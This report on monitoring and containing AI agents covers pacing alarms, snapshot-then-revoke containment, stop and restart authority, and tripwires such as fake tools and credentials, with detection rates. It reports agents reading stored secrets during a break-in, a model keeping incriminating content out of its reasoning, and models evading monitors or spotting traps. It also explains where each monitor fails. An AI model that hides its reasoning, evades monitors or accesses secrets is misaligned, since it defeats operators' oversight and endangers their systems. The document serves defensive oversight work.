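Tool errors need more care because the kind of failure matters. If 20 of the 30 calls failed, repeated failures of the same test would be fairly reassuring, but repeated refusals from a system unrelated to the bug would not be.

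The operator should next compare the agent with its siblings, the copies running similar tasks with the same model and tools. If only this agent sped up, a shared cause is unlikely. If they all did, then before treating the change as harmless, the operator should check whether they had read the same new document.

At this point somebody has to read the content. A second model can read it first, along with the user's request and the trace from shortly before the change, and pass anything it can't explain to a person. It may find that a developer added a large test suite at 01:55, or that the agent is opening customer contracts.

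The operator can slow the agent during the review, for example by capping it at its old pace. Over a 15-minute review, that cap would limit the agent to 30 calls, compared with 90 at its new pace. The operator can also require approval for sending, paying and deleting until the review ends.

| Response | When it fits | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The checks found a harmless cause | None |
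| Slow | The cause is still unknown | The task takes longer |
| Pause | The reviewer found something unexplained, or ran out of time | Work stops |
| Revoke credentials | There is evidence of compromise | Other jobs that depend on the agent fail too |

Pausing the model may not be enough, because scripts the agent started can keep running. AWS also warns that an agent whose process has stopped can restart with the same permissions if its credentials still work. The AWS containment sequence is to take a snapshot of the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations, then deny the agent all access, and then notify dependent systems so that they can switch to a fallback.

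Taking the snapshot first preserves evidence, but a slow snapshot could give the agent time to do more damage. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read stored secrets at an average of almost three a minute before responders began stopping the runs. At that rate, they would have read nearly 30 more during a ten-minute snapshot. An operator who can't take a snapshot quickly may do better to cut the network connection first.

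### Who may stop a run?

The person on call should be able to stop any run alone, without permission from the team that owns it. Restarting needs more caution, because a mistaken restart can let an attack continue, while a mistaken stop usually wastes some time. AWS therefore recommends automatic containment but wants more than one person to authorise putting an agent back to work.

OpenAI moved in this direction after early alarms failed to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target for monitors to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*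 (2026) adds that the company is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and that it plans fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

This reverses the burden of proof, since the run stops unless somebody can show that it should continue. But an hour would still allow about 320 more actions at the average pace of the attack's busiest day.

The rule also depends on what counts as a false alarm. If an alert counts as false once someone traces it to a known test, the rule would not have stopped the run behind the June port sweep.

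A rule that stops an agent if nobody reviews its alarm in time would work badly for pacing alarms alone. So many of these alarms are false that the rule would stop many healthy agents.

OpenAI's other changes include detection of intrusions and data theft, and "volumetric detection" of unusual amounts of traffic on approved network connections. Volumetric detection is the announced measure closest to monitoring pacing, but OpenAI has not published its thresholds. The company is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if the people paged don't respond.

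Most of the new monitoring examines content. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, then pass suspicious cases to more expensive investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI initially required this monitoring when its stronger models used tools in training and evaluations. By September, it covered all tool use in the public version of GPT-6 Astra.

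Reading what an agent writes also has limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. Monitoring pace is not a safe fallback, because Astra can also control its running time quite well.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misbehaviour in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions of runs. The objection is about monitors that read an agent's reasoning, but it applies even more to monitors that track pacing, because a much larger share of their alarms would probably be false.

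### Tripwires and pace

A tripwire is something no honest agent should touch, such as a fake tool or password. Touching one is much stronger evidence than a change of pace, because an ordinary hard task gives an agent no reason to do it. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems.

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested three kinds of check on agents in AgentDojo:

- three fake tools with names that suggest data theft or administrator access
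- five fake credentials, such as a password and a database address
- a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts and email domains

The checks caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. They raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs. On GPT-4o-mini, most alarms came from the approved list, which fired 120 times, compared with 15 for the fake tools. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests because the agents didn't browse the files where credentials are stored.

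The 100% for GPT-5-mini is hard to interpret, because another comparison in the same paper gives that model an attack success rate of zero. The 485 normal runs were only 97 tasks, each repeated five times on one model. Even if all the runs were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.79%. With 10 hijacks in 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean up to 79 false alarms and 9 real ones, a precision of about 10%. Precision is probably much better for the fake tools, which uncompromised agents have no use for. The approved list is more likely to cause false alarms, for example when a company adds a supplier and nobody updates the list.

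Rassul and Rashid also tried attacks designed to get around the checks. The checks missed none of the successful attacks on the two commercial models, but missed 5 of 17 on Llama 3.3 and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. Warning agents that a tool was a trap didn't reliably keep them from using it. However, these were all fairly old models that outsiders had hijacked. A recent model with a goal of its own might recognise a tool called "exfiltrate data to attacker server" as a test.

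The two approaches fail in different places:

| Case | Pacing | Tripwires and approved lists |
|---|---|---|
| One email to an unapproved address | Misses it | Catch it |
| Use of a planted password | Usually misses it | Catch it |
| Planted text that makes a model reason ten times longer | Often catches it | Miss it |
| A malicious tool that prolongs the work | Usually catches it | Miss it |
| Mass copying through a permitted tool | May catch it | Miss it |
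| A security flaw left out of a report | Misses it | Miss it |

An operator with time to set up only one kind of monitoring should normally start with the tripwires and approved lists, because they catch the short, harmful hijacks that pacing checks miss and their alarms are easier to act on. Pacing checks are the better first choice if the main worry is wasted money or a stuck agent.

### Privacy and cost

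A log of times and counts is less intrusive than a log of conversations, but it is still personal. The times when a coding agent is waiting for its developer show when the developer started work, took breaks and went home. An employer could use the same record to rank staff by speed, so the operator should limit who can see it and how long it is kept.

The content of a session is more sensitive than its timing. OpenTelemetry warns that its fields for messages and tool arguments may contain personal or confidential information, and Google's product requires customers to record both prompts and responses. A pacing monitor can run without this content, but investigating its alarms requires it. One compromise is to keep the pacing record for every session and store the content separately for a short time, opening it only after an alarm. OpenAI does something similar with its staff's use of coding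 agents. According to IT Brief UK, automated monitors scan the interactions, and people see only those that appear problematic.

Recording pacing takes little storage. The average TraceLab session has about 84 steps and 101 tool calls, so 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 1.9 million rows. At 500 bytes a row, that is less than a gigabyte a day. AgentShield's checks add less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call and require no extra model calls.

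Reading what an agent writes takes far more computing power than tracking its pacing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Investigating afterwards is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of model credits in six days to study about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or around $300 per transcript.
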